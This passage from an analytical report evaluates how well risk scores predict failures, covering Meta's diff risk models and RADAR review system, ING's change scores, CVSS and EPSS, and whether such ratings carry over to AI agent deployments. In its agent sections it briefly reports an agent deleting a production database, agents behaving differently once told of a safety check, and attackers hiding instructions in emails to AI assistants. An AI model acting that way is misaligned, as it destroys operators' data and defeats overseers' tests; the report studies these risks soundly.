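Most of the improvement came from fine-tuning on recorded failures. Abreu and colleagues also tested the same language model without fine-tuning, training only a small classifier on the model's internal representation of each diff. This version caught fewer SEVs than the regression at every level. The fine-tuned model also worked in a second organisation within Meta, where it caught 21.9%, 39.4% and 88.8% of 160 SEVs. This is encouraging, although both organisations share Meta's tools and engineering culture.

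Meta has also compared models with expert judgement, which is closer to how organisations assign risk tiers. Before it had a model, Meta asked an expert in each area to list the parts of the codebase where changes seemed most likely to cause a SEV. Mockus and colleagues found that gating every diff to those parts would have held back 27.3% of diffs and caught 38% of SEVs. Gating the same number of diffs at random would have caught about 27%.

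A simple model did much better than the experts. With the same share of diffs gated, a regression on five features of each file would have caught 56% of SEVs, and one that also considered the diff and its author would have caught 60.8%. The experts were at a disadvantage because they chose whole areas of code rather than individual files. They also could not adjust their list to gate, say, only 10% of diffs.

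### What happened when Meta used the models

Mockus and colleagues report two cases in which Meta used change risk models in production. Over three days of record traffic in July 2023, Meta gated 26% of diffs and had no major SEVs. During the following winter's holiday period, it gated 16%. Engineers landed 42% more diffs than in the previous winter, and SEVs fell by 52%.

This is good evidence that Meta could relax its code freezes without a disaster, but much weaker evidence of how many failures the model prevented, because many other things could have changed between the two winters.

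A rough calculation suggests that the model doesn't explain the whole fall. If diffs were about as risky in both winters, Meta should have expected at least 42% more SEVs without gating, because it had 42% more diffs. In the historical test, the model caught 60.8% of SEVs by gating 27.3% of diffs, so it should catch fewer by gating 16%. But even if it had caught and prevented 60.8%, Meta would still have had about 56% as many SEVs as the year before (1.42 × 0.392), which is a fall of 44% rather than 52%.

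Gating probably had a smaller effect than this, since engineers landed more than a third of the gated diffs anyway after giving a reason. The previous winter also had a code freeze, which should already have kept SEVs down. Better testing, safer diffs or luck may account for the rest. Luck is hard to rule out because Mockus and colleagues give only the percentage change in SEVs, not the counts.

Gating may also have postponed some failures rather than prevented them. A diff held until January can still cause a SEV then. Mockus and colleagues say that the main purpose of Meta's weekend freezes is to delay SEVs until weekdays, when more engineers are available to fix them.

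A randomised trial avoids most of these problems. *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale* (Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, 2026) reported one on 15,794 of Meta's riskiest diffs. Half went through normal review. The other half got an extra expert reviewer and a warning if the author tried to land the diff without dealing with the risk. In the second group, authors abandoned 13% more diffs, and 9.6% more diffs finished with a score below the high-risk threshold.

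But the trial didn't report SEVs, and a lower score doesn't necessarily mean a safer diff. Authors could see the warning and rework the diff until it went away. SEVs may also have been too rare for the trial to detect a reduction. If 0.9% of these diffs caused a SEV, as in the 2023 test, each group would have had about 70 SEVs, and even a 20% reduction would have been hard to distinguish from chance.

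Meta says that during a partner event in 2024 it landed more than 10,000 changes that a freeze would have blocked, with "minimal production impact". It doesn't say how many SEVs followed.

### Why Prime Video's figures look so good

Amazon's Prime Video also wants to avoid freezing all its code during live sports. In *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026), Kurup, Suh and colleagues tested a model on 2,980 commits (saved code changes), 149 of which had caused an incident serious enough for a formal review. The model used only features of the code and the change, not the author or the file's past failures.

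Their best model had an F1 score of 0.846. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only when both are high. The model's precision was 92.6% and its recall was 78.8%, so it caught about 117 of the 149 risky commits, with about nine false alarms.

Prime Video's results are far better than Meta's, and its higher base rate of 5% explains only part of the gap. With the same recall and false-alarm rate at Meta's base rate, the Prime Video model's precision would fall to about 29%. That is still roughly 30 times the precision of Meta's best model at the 5% level, with three times the recall. The design of Prime Video's test suggests that the rest of the gap comes from an easier test rather than an extraordinarily good model.

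Kurup and colleagues divided the commits into ten random groups and predicted each group with a model trained on the other nine. The model could therefore learn from commits made after the ones it was predicting. The 149 risky commits also came from only 100 code reviews, so some reviews contributed more than one. Commits from the same review are likely to touch the same files. If two of them are risky, a random split will put them in different groups about 90% of the time, and the model that predicts one will have been trained on the other.

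Several features describe the files that a commit changes, such as their length and complexity, and these often barely differ from one commit to the next. XGBoost, the decision-tree method behind the 0.846, might use them to identify files that caused an incident in its training data. A logistic regression is much less able to memorise individual files, and its F1 on the same data was only 0.145. The gap could also arise because XGBoost can find genuine patterns that a regression would miss.

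The choice of packages (separate units of code) is another problem. Kurup and colleagues took the risky commits from the 40 packages with the most incident-linked reviews, which they could identify only after the incidents. If the safe commits came from a wider range of packages, the model could score well just by recognising those 40. If the safe commits also came from those 40, the result might not apply to other packages. Either way, the test doesn't show that the model works on new projects, which is one of its intended uses.

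A better test would hold out whole packages and train only on earlier commits. Kurup and colleagues leave a time-ordered test to future work. The 92.6% and 78.8% they describe as results on "held-out 2024 production data" are exactly the averages from the random folds, so they don't add independent evidence. The model also had an F1 of 0.771 on 22,300 commits from 14 open-source projects, again with random folds.

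The researchers also gave the commits to Claude Sonnet 4.5, a general-purpose model from 2025, along with six labelled examples. Its recall was 77.9% but its precision was only 15.7%, giving an F1 of 0.261. XGBoost could have memorised Prime Video's files from the training folds, while Claude could not, so the gap between them may overstate XGBoost's advantage on unfamiliar code.

### Which features carry the signal

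At Meta, the best predictor by far is whether a file has been involved in a SEV before. In Mockus and colleagues' model of individual diffs, a file's previous SEVs improved the model's fit to past data by 488 points, compared with 91 for belonging to a core service and 80 for the amount of code. No other feature reached 30.

The result for core services partly reflects how Meta defines a SEV. The same bug is more likely to count as a serious failure if it affects a service that everyone depends on. A rating based on criticality could therefore predict recorded SEVs even if engineers made no more mistakes in critical code than in other code.

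The size of a commit seems to have some predictive value, but it adds little once a model includes features of the code's structure. When Kurup and colleagues removed measures of size, such as lines added and deleted, F1 went from 0.846 to 0.848. A model with only those measures still scored 0.565, whereas flagging every commit would score about 0.10. The random folds also weaken the conclusion that size adds little, because file features benefit most if the model is memorising files.

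Changes that touched more files were fairly consistently riskier. This was true in both the open-source and commercial projects that Kamei and colleagues studied, and at Meta.

Developer experience is a less consistent predictor. Having made more previous changes was associated with lower risk in three of the open-source projects, but with higher risk in two others and in one commercial project. Kamei and colleagues suggest that experienced developers may get the hardest work. At Meta, a developer's past work on the same files had no statistically significant effect once the model included the other features.

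Findings on ownership also depend on the setting. According to Kamei and colleagues, Bird and others found that components of Windows Vista and Windows 7 with more developers had more failures. This fits the idea that code gets worse when many people who don't own it change it. But in a study of four open-source projects, Rahman and Devanbu found that faulty code was less likely to have had several authors. Similarly, among the 11 projects, having more past developers was associated with higher risk in three commercial projects and lower risk in two open-source ones.

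Some features raise the risk score when one would expect them to lower it. Meta's model gives higher scores to diffs with more reviewers and to files with better test coverage. Mockus and colleagues think this is because engineers can often tell which changes are dangerous and check them more thoroughly, but still miss some problems. Meta avoids deploying a model that seems to discourage testing, and it can usually replace such a feature with a related one without losing much accuracy.

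### From offline tests to live use

There is no good general estimate of how much less accurate change risk models are in live use. Bludau and Pretschner say in *Feature Sets in Just-in-Time Defect Prediction* (2022) that industry still makes little use of these models because their performance varies.

*Deployment of a change-level software defect prediction solution into an industrial setting* (Eken, Tufan and colleagues, 2021) makes the most direct comparison, between an ordinary offline test and an online one at Ericsson Turkey. In the online test, the model could use only the labels available at the time of each prediction. The online model matched the offline one, so a large drop in performance isn't inevitable.

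The length of the gap between the training data and the new commits affected the share of defects detected by 37%, and the time between model updates affected it by 18%. After tuning, the company deployed a version with an eight-month gap and an update every three days, which detected 73% of defects. The long gap presumably helped by giving defects time to surface before the model learned from the labels. Performance still fluctuated over time, and Eken and colleagues planned to investigate why.

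Meta's live results don't include a comparable recall figure, which would be hard to produce. If an author fixes or abandons a diff after a warning, nobody finds out whether the original version would have caused a SEV.

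## Rule-based risk ratings tested against what happened

Change risk models learn from past failures which features matter and by how much, whereas experts choose the factors, scores and cut-offs for agent tiers. The closest precedents for agent tiers are therefore other expert-designed ratings that researchers later compared with outcomes. Good data exist for two of them: a bank's risk score for changes to its IT systems, and the standard severity score for vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that an attacker could exploit.

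Both ratings did better than guessing, but not by much. Changes in the bank's high tier were about 1.7 times as likely as the average change to cause a serious incident. Vulnerabilities with a high or critical severity score were about 1.5 times as likely as average to be attacked.

### ING's risk score for IT changes

ING is a multinational bank whose 15,000 engineers deploy thousands of IT changes each month. *Learning from Change* (Kapel, Lennartz and colleagues, 2026) describes how software scores each planned change from 0 to 100 using rules the bank set. Some rules cover how likely the change is to fail, based on how many services it affects, how complex the deployment is, and whether there have been incidents before. Others cover the damage a failure could do, based on factors such as whether the system is critical for financial reporting and how easily staff could restore it. Scores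 up to 33 are low risk, 34 to 59 medium, and 60 or more high. The people who approve changes use the score to decide whether a change is ready.

This is very similar to how organisations tier agents, except that ING has records of what happened after each change. Kapel and colleagues studied 175,000 changes from November 2022 to October 2023. They counted a change as harmful if staff had named it as the cause of an incident in the top two of the bank's five priority levels. About 2.4% of the changes, roughly 4,000, met that test.

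The researchers then tested the rules on the last two months of data, about 30,000 changes, treating a high tier as a prediction that the change would cause an incident. Only 4% of high-tier changes caused one. The score's AUC was 0.55 (0.56 in the paper's text), close to the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

They also trained three models on the first eight months of data and used the next two months to choose each model's cut-off. All three combine many small decision trees.

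| Rating | Precision | AUC | "Weighted recall" |
|---|---|---|---|
| ING's rules | 4% | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| HGBC | 2% | 0.61 | 0.86 |
| XGBoost | 5% | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| LightGBM | 2% | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| LightGBM with team data | 4% | 0.60 | 0.93 |

The last model also used records of how each team's earlier changes and releases had gone. ING could link only about half of its changes to those records, so the drop in AUC from 0.67 to 0.60 may partly reflect a different set of changes.

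### Why "weighted recall" is misleading

Kapel and colleagues conclude that LightGBM is the best model, mainly because of its weighted recall. They interpret the rules' 0.56 as meaning that the rules identified 56% of the relevant cases. But their formula doesn't measure that. It calculates recall separately for harmful and harmless changes, then averages the two according to how many changes are in each class:

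weighted recall = Σ (n_c / N) × (TP_c / n_c) = Σ TP_c / N

Here n_c is the number of changes in a class, TP_c is the number of those rated correctly, and N is the total number of changes. The n_c cancels, so weighted recall is the number of correct ratings divided by N, which is the same as accuracy.

Calling every change safe would therefore score about 0.98, higher than any of the models, while catching no incidents. Kapel and colleagues also describe weighting changes by severity, with 5 for a change that caused a top-priority incident, 3 for the next level and 1 for a harmless change. If the yearly incident rate held in the test months, calling every change safe would still score between 0.89 and 0.93 with those weights, roughly matching the best models.

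The rules' reported accuracy of 0.56 is also inconsistent with the paper's weighted F2 score for them, which is 0.88. This score combines precision and recall for each class and favours recall. A rating that is right about only 56% of changes couldn't score much above 0.6, whereas 0.88 would fit an accuracy of about 87%. The 0.56 may be a simple average of the recall for the two classes, which would explain why it is so close to the AUC. If so, the 0.56 and the 0.91 it is compared with are different measures.

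The published figures allow a rough estimate of ordinary recall, assuming that 2.4% of the test changes were harmful and that the figures don't include the priority weights. About 720 of the 30,000 test changes would then have caused an incident:

- LightGBM flagged about 2,100 changes and caught about 40 of the 720, or 6%. Picking 2,100 changes at random would have caught about 50.
- XGBoost flagged about 2,900 and caught about 140, or 20%.
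- The rules put about 3,600 in the high tier and also caught about 140.

These estimates are sensitive to rounding, since a precision of 2% could be anything from 1.5% to 2.5%. Still, they suggest that the model with the highest weighted recall of the three missed nearly all the harmful changes. Kapel and colleagues wanted to catch as many harmful changes as possible, but they chose cut-offs using a measure on which a model scores well mostly by not flagging changes. XGBoost, for instance, flagged a change only if the change scored at least 98 out of 100.

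AUC is more informative than accuracy because it doesn't depend on the cut-off, and a rating that calls everything safe scores no better than chance. Kapel and colleagues caution that AUC can mislead when harmful cases are rare. A rating with a good AUC can still have very low precision, as Meta's models do, which is a reason to report precision and ordinary recall as well, but not to prefer accuracy.

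All the fitted models had a higher AUC than the rules. The best, XGBoost, scored 0.71, about the same as the older of Meta's two models (roughly 0.70). So learning from outcomes seems to have helped at ING, though by less than the headline figures imply.

### Why the rules did so badly

The test should have favoured ING's rules about damage, even though combining damage with probability might make the rules worse at ranking changes by probability alone. The test counted only serious incidents and, as at Meta, a fault is more likely to count as serious if it hits a critical system.

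The fitted LightGBM model gives some clues about what the rules missed. Its predictions were influenced most by the words in the description of the change, the system being changed and the team responsible. Of the factors in ING's rules, only the rating for a system's availability was among the 15 most influential. Deployment complexity had little effect, even though it sounds like an obvious warning sign. This is fairly weak evidence, because LightGBM wasn't a very good predictor itself.

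The rules also depend on people filling in tickets and inventories correctly, a weakness they share with agent tiers.

A more charitable explanation is that the rules worked. Approvers could see the scores, and they may have demanded better testing or a safer plan for high-risk changes. Any changes they rejected never reached production, so they aren't in the data. Both effects would make the high tier look less dangerous than it was, and so make the ratings look less accurate. The fitted models have an advantage because they were trained on outcomes after this scrutiny, while the rules were meant to estimate the risk before it. Kapel and colleagues don't report how much extra scrutiny high-risk changes received, so it's hard to say how much of the poor result this explains.

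*SENTRY* (Arulpragasam and Henrysson, 2026) reports a similar problem from a second bank, the Royal Bank of Canada. It describes the questionnaires that large financial institutions use to rate IT changes as subjective, easy to game and poor at picking out the changes that later trigger major incidents. The replacement built at the bank, which learns from past incidents, had an AUC of 0.87 and detected high-risk changes at about 3.25 times the rate of the existing process. If "rate" means recall, the existing process caught at most 31% of high-risk changes, since the new model can't catch more than 100%. These figures come from the people who built the replacement, but the gap is large.

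### How CVSS scores a vulnerability

Security teams have far more vulnerabilities than they can fix. Research on hundreds of companies, cited in *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023), found that the typical company fixed only 15.5% of its open vulnerabilities in a month. Many teams use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) to decide what to fix first. It scores each vulnerability from 0 to 10, with 7 to 8.9 rated high and 9 or more rated critical.

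Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues (2026), in *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge*, set out the formulas. In version 3, for a flaw whose effects stay within the vulnerable component, they are:

Exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges required × user interaction

Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]

Score = Exploitability + Impact, up to a maximum of 10

An analyst picks a level for each item, such as "network" or "physical" for the attack vector, and each level has a fixed number. C, I and A are the losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability. If anyone on the internet can use a flaw without an account, special conditions or a victim's click, and the flaw gives them full control, exploitability is 3.9 and impact is 5.9, for a total of 9.8. These are the highest values the two parts can take under these formulas, so impact makes up about 60%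 of the highest possible total.

CVSS has optional metrics for things that change over time, such as whether attack code is available. But Jacobs and colleagues point out that NIST, the US body that distributes the scores at scale, assigns only the base metrics. These don't change after disclosure, so a vulnerability's base score stays the same however many attackers use it.

CVSS ratings are also inconsistent. Hellsten and colleagues cite a survey of 196 CVSS users by Wunder and others, in which different people rated the same vulnerability differently and some disagreed with their own earlier ratings, largely because the definitions were ambiguous. CVSS has had several revisions and years of heavy use, so it would be surprising if newer agent schemes were more consistent without testing.

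### CVSS against recorded attacks

Researchers have long doubted that CVSS scores match the risk of attack. In *Comparing vulnerability severity and exploits using case-control studies*, Allodi and Massacci (2014) compared vulnerabilities that attackers had exploited with similar ones. Jacobs and colleagues list this among several studies in which CVSS did poorly at ranking exploited vulnerabilities above the rest.

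The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) is an attempt to improve on rule-based ratings by learning from attacks. *EPSS*, a post by Empirical Security, the company that develops the system, contrasts this with the usual approach in cybersecurity, which is to pick some elements that feel important, give each a weight and combine them with basic arithmetic. That also fairly describes most agent tiering schemes.

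*Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (2019), which introduced the first version of EPSS, tested it and CVSS on 6,550 vulnerabilities. Attackers exploited 276 of these, or 4.2%. Of the 432 vulnerabilities with the top CVSS score of 10, they exploited 41, or 9.5%, which is more than twice the overall rate. But the other 235 exploited vulnerabilities scored below 10. Fixing every vulnerability with a CVSS score of 7 or more would have covered 62.7% of all the exploited ones and required 2,773 fixes. Using EPSS, a team could have covered the same share with 1,091 fixes.

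That version of EPSS used only 16 features so that it could run in a spreadsheet. The third version used 1,477, including whether anyone had published attack code for the vulnerability, whether hacking tools covered it, and how often people mentioned it on Twitter. Jacobs and colleagues trained this version on data up to October 2022 and compared its scores on 1 December with attacks over the next 30 days. Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* reports a similar comparison for the version released in 2025.

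In the table, effort is the share of all vulnerabilities that a team would have to fix. The 2022 test holds effort roughly equal, and the 2025 test holds recall roughly equal.

| Test | Vulnerabilities to fix | Precision | Recall | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | CVSS 9.1 or more | 6.1% | 33.5% | about 15% |
| 2022 | Highest EPSS scores, version 3 | 24.1% | 90.4% | about 15% |
| 2025 | CVSS 7 or more | 6% | 74.6% | 50.7% |
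| 2025 | Highest EPSS scores, version 4 | 47% | about 75% | 6% |

Dividing recall by effort shows how much better a rule is than picking at random. In the 2025 test, the CVSS rule flagged 50.7% of all vulnerabilities and found 74.6% of the attacked ones, 1.5 times as many as random picks would find. EPSS did about 12 times as well as random picks. The AUC for CVSS is about 0.62, somewhat better than for ING's rules, though an AUC calculated from a single cut-off is only rough.

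CVSS's recall of 74.6%, the share of attacked vulnerabilities it flags, is less impressive than it seems because a coin flip would flag half of them.

A simple rule of fixing only the vulnerabilities covered by Metasploit, a toolkit of ready-made attacks, was more precise than CVSS. In the 2022 test, a team following it would have fixed about 1% of all vulnerabilities, with a precision of 60.5% and a recall of 14.9%. Despite the low recall, a team with little time would have done far better to start with these vulnerabilities than with those CVSS scored as critical.

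EPSS scores, unlike CVSS scores, are probabilities, and they are fairly well calibrated. Jacobs and colleagues report a Brier score of 0.016. The Brier score is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, so lower is better. Forecasting the base rate of about 4% for every vulnerability would have given a score of about 0.04.

The newest figures come from Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here*, which announced version 5 for June 2026. Version 5 scored 0.633 on data from May 2026, against 0.514 for version 4, on a ranking measure where guessing scores about 0.025 and a perfect model scores 1. Empirical Security also said that version 3 slowly lost accuracy over its two years of use. Fitted ratings need regular updates, especially when they predict the behaviour of people who adapt.

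### How much EPSS really foresees

These comparisons probably make EPSS look better than it is, partly because its developers ran them and partly because attackers tend to keep using the same vulnerabilities. Jacobs and colleagues' data contain 6.4 million observations of a vulnerability under attack on a given day, covering 12,243 vulnerabilities, or an average of more than 500 days of attacks each. A model can therefore do well in December largely by identifying vulnerabilities that attackers were already using in October. This is useful to a team with a backlog, but it's much easier than predicting the first attack on a vulnerability.

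*Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether risk scores for 600 vulnerabilities in Microsoft products predicted which ones attackers would exploit. Of those later added to the catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities kept by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, fewer than 20% had an EPSS score above 0.5 at any point before they were added. CVSS scores, by contrast, tended to be higher for the vulnerabilities that attackers later exploited.

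A cut-off of 0.5 is harsh, though. In the 2022 test, a cut-off of 0.088 was enough to catch 82% of attacked vulnerabilities, so a score of 0.3 would have put a vulnerability near the front of the queue. The timing, on the other hand, may make EPSS look better than it is. *Ties at the Top* (2026) points out that CISA's catalogue records when the agency listed a vulnerability, not when attacks began, so some EPSS scores may have risen only because attacks were already under way. Koscinski and colleagues' result gives good reason to doubt that EPSS can reliably foresee first attacks, but it doesn't show that CVSS is better for deciding what to fix, because CVSS can score most exploited vulnerabilities highly simply by scoring so many vulnerabilities highly.

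Jacobs and colleagues count any recorded attempt as an attack, even if it failed or the target didn't have the vulnerability. Many attempts harm nobody, so this outcome is much broader than an incident. Their sensors also detect attacks over the internet better than attacks on, for example, medical devices or industrial equipment. A record of actual losses would be a fairer test of CVSS, since most of its score concerns impact.

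The broad definition has one big advantage over ING's data, which is that precautions prompted by a high rating hide much less of the rating's accuracy. If a company fixes a vulnerability because of its high score, attackers may still try to exploit it, and the sensors will record the attempt. The weak result for CVSS is therefore harder to explain away than the weak result for ING's rules.

### What a severity rating is still good for

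According to its documentation, CVSS measures technical severity rather than risk, as Empirical Security acknowledges. The Cloud Security Alliance defends its agent tiers in the same way. The defence has the same weakness for CVSS, because people use the score to decide what to fix first.

Allodi and Massacci note that US policies suggested using CVSS to measure the risk of individual vulnerabilities and acting accordingly. A team that fixes every vulnerability scored above 7 is using severity to predict attacks, and it spends about 94% of its effort on vulnerabilities that nobody attacks in the following month.

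Dropping severity would also be a mistake. Hellsten and colleagues compared four scoring systems on a reconstruction of the Ukrainian power grid network that was attacked in 2015. Substation equipment gets very low EPSS scores because most criminals would struggle to profit from attacking it. A power company that set its priorities by EPSS alone might secure that equipment last, even though a successful attack could cut power to many people. The four systems disagreed widely, and Hellsten and colleagues suggest combining them.

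US policy has moved in that direction. In June 2026, CISA (2026) ordered federal agencies to fix high-risk vulnerabilities quickly and put off lower-risk ones. According to Digital Watch's *CISA updates vulnerability remediation rules*, agencies must consider whether the affected system is exposed, whether the vulnerability is in CISA's catalogue of exploited ones, whether attackers could automate the attack, and how much technical damage it would do. Severity is now one of four criteria, alongside direct evidence of exploitation.

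A risk rating can include a factor for likelihood and still predict incidents poorly. ING's rules included a history of incidents, and CVSS includes how easy an attack would be. Experts chose these sensible-sounding factors, but both rankings were weak, and only comparing the ratings with what happened could show this.

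## What carries over from code changes to agents

Change risk models can pick out the diffs most likely to cause a failure, so it is natural to hope that a rating could do the same for agents. That inference needs five things to be true of agent deployments that are roughly true of code changes:

1. There are many comparable units to learn from.
2. People can trace each failure to one unit.
3. The unit stays the same after someone scores it.
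4. Features known in advance carry information about failure.
5. The past resembles the future.

None of these assumptions holds as well for whole deployments as for diffs, though they hold better for individual agent actions than for deployments. The weakest is that the unit stays the same. The closest direct test comes from Meta, which lets some agent-written diffs go live without human review if they pass a series of automatic checks. Diffs that went through this system caused production incidents at one fiftieth of the rate of other diffs, but that result provides very little evidence about whether capability or autonomy tiers work.

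### Many comparable units

Meta's test of its Diff Risk Score used 305 serious failures. An organisation with 1,000 agent deployments, 2% of which cause an incident each year, would need about 15 years to collect that many incidents, and few of its original agents would still be running by then.

Organisations could pool their data, but agent deployments vary much more than code changes do. A customer service agent and an agent that repairs drilling data have different tools and users, and they fail in different ways.

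Pooling data from different agents can mislead even when all of them write code. *Reliable Mining of Heterogeneous AI Coding-Agent Data* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) covers 71,677 pull requests, GitHub's equivalent of diffs, from six coding agents. Maintainers merged 55.6% of the pull requests that had a line crediting a co-author and 77.5% of the rest, so the line looks like a warning sign. But OpenAI's Codex wrote half of all the pull requests, almost never included the line, and had an unusually high merge rate. Without Codex, pull requests with the line were 23.7 percentage points more likely to be merged than those without it.

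The same thing could happen with risk tiers. Suppose most of a company's high-tier agents work in a department with excellent testing. The high tier might then have fewer incidents than the low tier, even if high-tier agents are more likely to cause incidents than low-tier agents in the same department.

Large datasets can also hold less information than their size suggests. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests from 2,807 repositories. Half came from 22 repositories, and one repository supplied 8,913. A model could do well on such data by learning patterns specific to a few projects.

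### Tracing a failure to one unit

Engineers can't trace every software failure to one change either. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (2026), which describes a large technology company under a pseudonym, covers only outages that staff could attribute to a particular code change. A model built from those outages doesn't account for failures that several changes cause together.

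Tracing an incident to an agent deployment is sometimes easy. At PocketOS, there is no doubt about which deployment deleted the database, though people can argue about whether to blame the agent, the token or Railway's deletion rules.

Attributing an incident to one agent gets harder when several agents share state, such as a database or a common memory. Suppose a purchasing agent records the wrong stock level, and a sales agent reads that figure and cancels a customer's order. The sales agent caused the harm directly, but it was working correctly and the purchasing agent had made the error. If the two agents are in different tiers, counting the incident against one rather than the other changes both tiers' incident rates.

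*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, warns that interactions between agents can produce failures that no single organisation's controls can reach. Each agent's tier could be reasonable on its own and still not reflect the danger of the combination. Testing agents separately may not reveal that danger. In sandbox experiments by Zhao and colleagues, tests that started from a clean state in a shared workspace wrongly predicted what happened in live runs.

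### A unit that stays the same

A diff is a fixed piece of text, though the code around it may change after it lands. Editing the diff creates a new version, which the company can score again.

An agent deployment can change a lot without anyone filling in a new form. The provider might update the model without changing its name, so the company's settings look the same as they did at the review. Zhao and colleagues point out that an undeclared model change makes earlier logs unrepresentative of what the agent will do next. The same is true of an undeclared change to a tool.

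Someone might also add a new tool. An assistant that drafts replies to suppliers is fairly harmless, but once a colleague connects it to the payments system, the same misreading of an invoice can cost money. Even a change to the software framework around the model could matter a great deal, as it did in the coding trials by Qu and colleagues.

Agents can also react to oversight, whereas a diff doesn't change in response to its risk score. An agent that knows about a safety check may behave differently before the check blocks anything. Zhao and colleagues found that telling the agent about a check was enough to make their predictions of its live behaviour wrong.

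An organisation can rescore a deployment whenever its tools or permissions change, but that doesn't help when the provider updates the model without announcing it. Rescoring also makes it hard to build a long record, because a year of data on a deployment that changes every month describes twelve slightly different agents.

### Features known in advance

Some facts about a deployment, such as whether the agent has write access, are clearly informative before launch. It is less clear which facts predict how often an agent fails. The pull request data suggest that facts about the agent may not be the most useful predictors.

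Yu and colleagues built a model to predict whether maintainers would merge a pull request, adding information in stages. Adding which agent wrote the pull request raised the model's AUC from 0.774 to 0.786. Adding how many pull requests the repository had received before raised it further, to 0.815. Information about the repository therefore improved the predictions more than the agent's identity did. This fits Meta's finding that the best predictor of a serious failure was whether the same file had been involved in one before.

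Merging a pull request is very different from causing an incident, so this evidence is only suggestive. Still, CBRA and ARC focus on what the agent can do and access, and neither scores how often the systems the agent works on have failed.

### A future like the past

*KG-Commit* (2026) cites work by McIntosh and Kamei, who found that the changes that introduce bugs are a "moving target" and that change risk models degrade over time.

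Agents seem to change faster. Yu and colleagues also tested a stricter model that used only information available when each pull request was opened. Its AUC was 0.741 on shuffled data, but 0.641 when they trained it on pull requests from before mid-August 2025 and tested it on later ones.

Predictions may also fail for new agents. Yu and colleagues tested their full model on each of six agents after training it on the other five. The AUC was between 0.66 and 0.80 for five of the agents, but 0.422 for Codex, which is worse than guessing. The patterns that separated good pull requests from bad ones for the other agents were slightly misleading for Codex. A tiering scheme based on last year's agents could fail in the same way when a company adopts a new one.

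Attackers deliberately change their methods, which makes past incidents a weaker guide to future ones. Most software bugs are accidents, but someone who hides instructions in emails to an AI assistant can search for the weakest check by seeing which wordings fail and trying others. Once an attack works, they can use it on every deployment with the same weakness, so a hundred months without incidents may be followed by many incidents in a week.

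### How Meta's RADAR works

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system that decides which diffs can land without a human reviewer. Meta built it because reviewers couldn't keep up with the number of diffs per developer, which rose 51% in a year. AI agents were responsible for over 80% of the increase.

Many of the agent-written diffs come from RACER, an AI coding agent that follows "runbooks". A runbook is a saved prompt for one kind of job, such as removing code that nothing uses. A RACER diff has to pass these checks:

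1. **Source type.** RADAR first identifies who or what wrote the diff. Scripts that make the same fixed edit every time, with no AI involved, can skip the later checks once staff have approved the script. Human-written diffs take a separate route with a stricter default risk threshold.
2. **Track record.** Over the previous 60 days, the runbook must have caused no production incidents and had few reverts (landed diffs that someone later undid). Human reviewers must have rejected few of its diffs, and it must have landed a minimum number of them. Meta also caps how many diffs each runbook can land per day and permanently blocks some that have caused incidents.
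3. **Fixed rules.** The diff can't touch certain kinds of code, such as open-source code or code that falls under financial reporting law.
4. **Risk score.** The Diff Risk Score must put the diff among the safest 20%, or the safest 50% if the runbook is on an approved list.
5. **Automated review.** A language model reads the diff and sorts each change into safe or risky categories. It must find only safe changes, such as new tests or comments, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10.
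6. **Validation.** The diff must pass deterministic checks, meaning ones that don't depend on a model's judgement. It then waits for a set period in which a person can still reject it.

A diff that fails any check goes to a human reviewer. Organisations within Meta can adjust the thresholds, and one has loosened its risk threshold for bots so much that it has practically no effect.

By the time of the paper, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 diffs and landed 331,720 of them. Both totals include human-written diffs. The revert rate for RADAR diffs was one third of the rate for diffs outside RADAR, and the production incident rate was one fiftieth.

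Meta also relaxed the risk threshold from the 25th to the 50th percentile, so the safest half of diffs qualified instead of the safest quarter. The approval rate afterwards was 60.31%. Adams and colleagues conclude that the change allowed more automation without making the system less safe. That may well be right, but they give only overall incident figures, not separate rates for before and after the change.

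### What one fiftieth means

The result is good evidence that the whole filter selects safe changes, because a difference that large over half a million diffs is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The exact ratio is less certain, because Adams and colleagues base the rates on all the diffs RADAR reviewed, including the 203,570 it didn't land. If none of those ever landed, the rates per landed diff would be about 1.6 times higher. The incident rate would still be far lower than for other diffs, at about one thirty-first, and the revert rate would be just over half.

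It is harder to tell which checks caused the difference, but the risk score probably accounts for only part of it. In Meta's 2023 test, the safest half of diffs contained 11.5% of the serious failures, so a diff in that half was about one eighth as likely to cause one as a diff in the riskier half. The other checks, easier jobs, or both would have to explain the rest of the drop to one fiftieth.

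RADAR did have easier jobs. It is meant for diffs of low to medium complexity, and its automated reviewer approves changes like added comments and tidier code. Incidents also fell much further than reverts. If these diffs simply contained fewer errors, we would expect both to fall by similar amounts. The difference suggests that many of the remaining errors were in places where they could do little harm. Some reverts are also precautions, which would keep the revert rate up.

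RADAR doesn't test whether a capability or autonomy tier predicts anything. The agent, RACER, has the same capability whether its diffs pass or fail. The diffs differ in the job, the runbook's record and their content. If two runbooks made identical edits, RADAR would block the one with a history of reverts. A company that gave RACER a single tier would have to choose one level of review for all these diffs.

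The source types in the first check are the closest thing RADAR has to tiers. Incident rates for each type would be useful, but the published figures combine the types.

Adams and colleagues acknowledge most of the other limits. Meta didn't assign diffs to RADAR at random, so diffs inside and outside the system may differ in unmeasured ways. The eligibility rules and the mix of diffs changed during the rollout, and other changes may have coincided with the new threshold. Engineers sometimes fix a fault without recording an incident, and when several diffs land close together, it can be hard to tell which one caused an incident. Meta also has unusually good testing and staged releases, so another company might get worse results from the same checks.

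According to one footnote, experts examined all the production incidents. The wording is unclear, but they seem to have thought that a human reviewer wouldn't have caught any of them. If so, removing the reviewer did little harm in those cases, though the experts were judging after the incidents had happened.

### Predicting what happens to agents' pull requests

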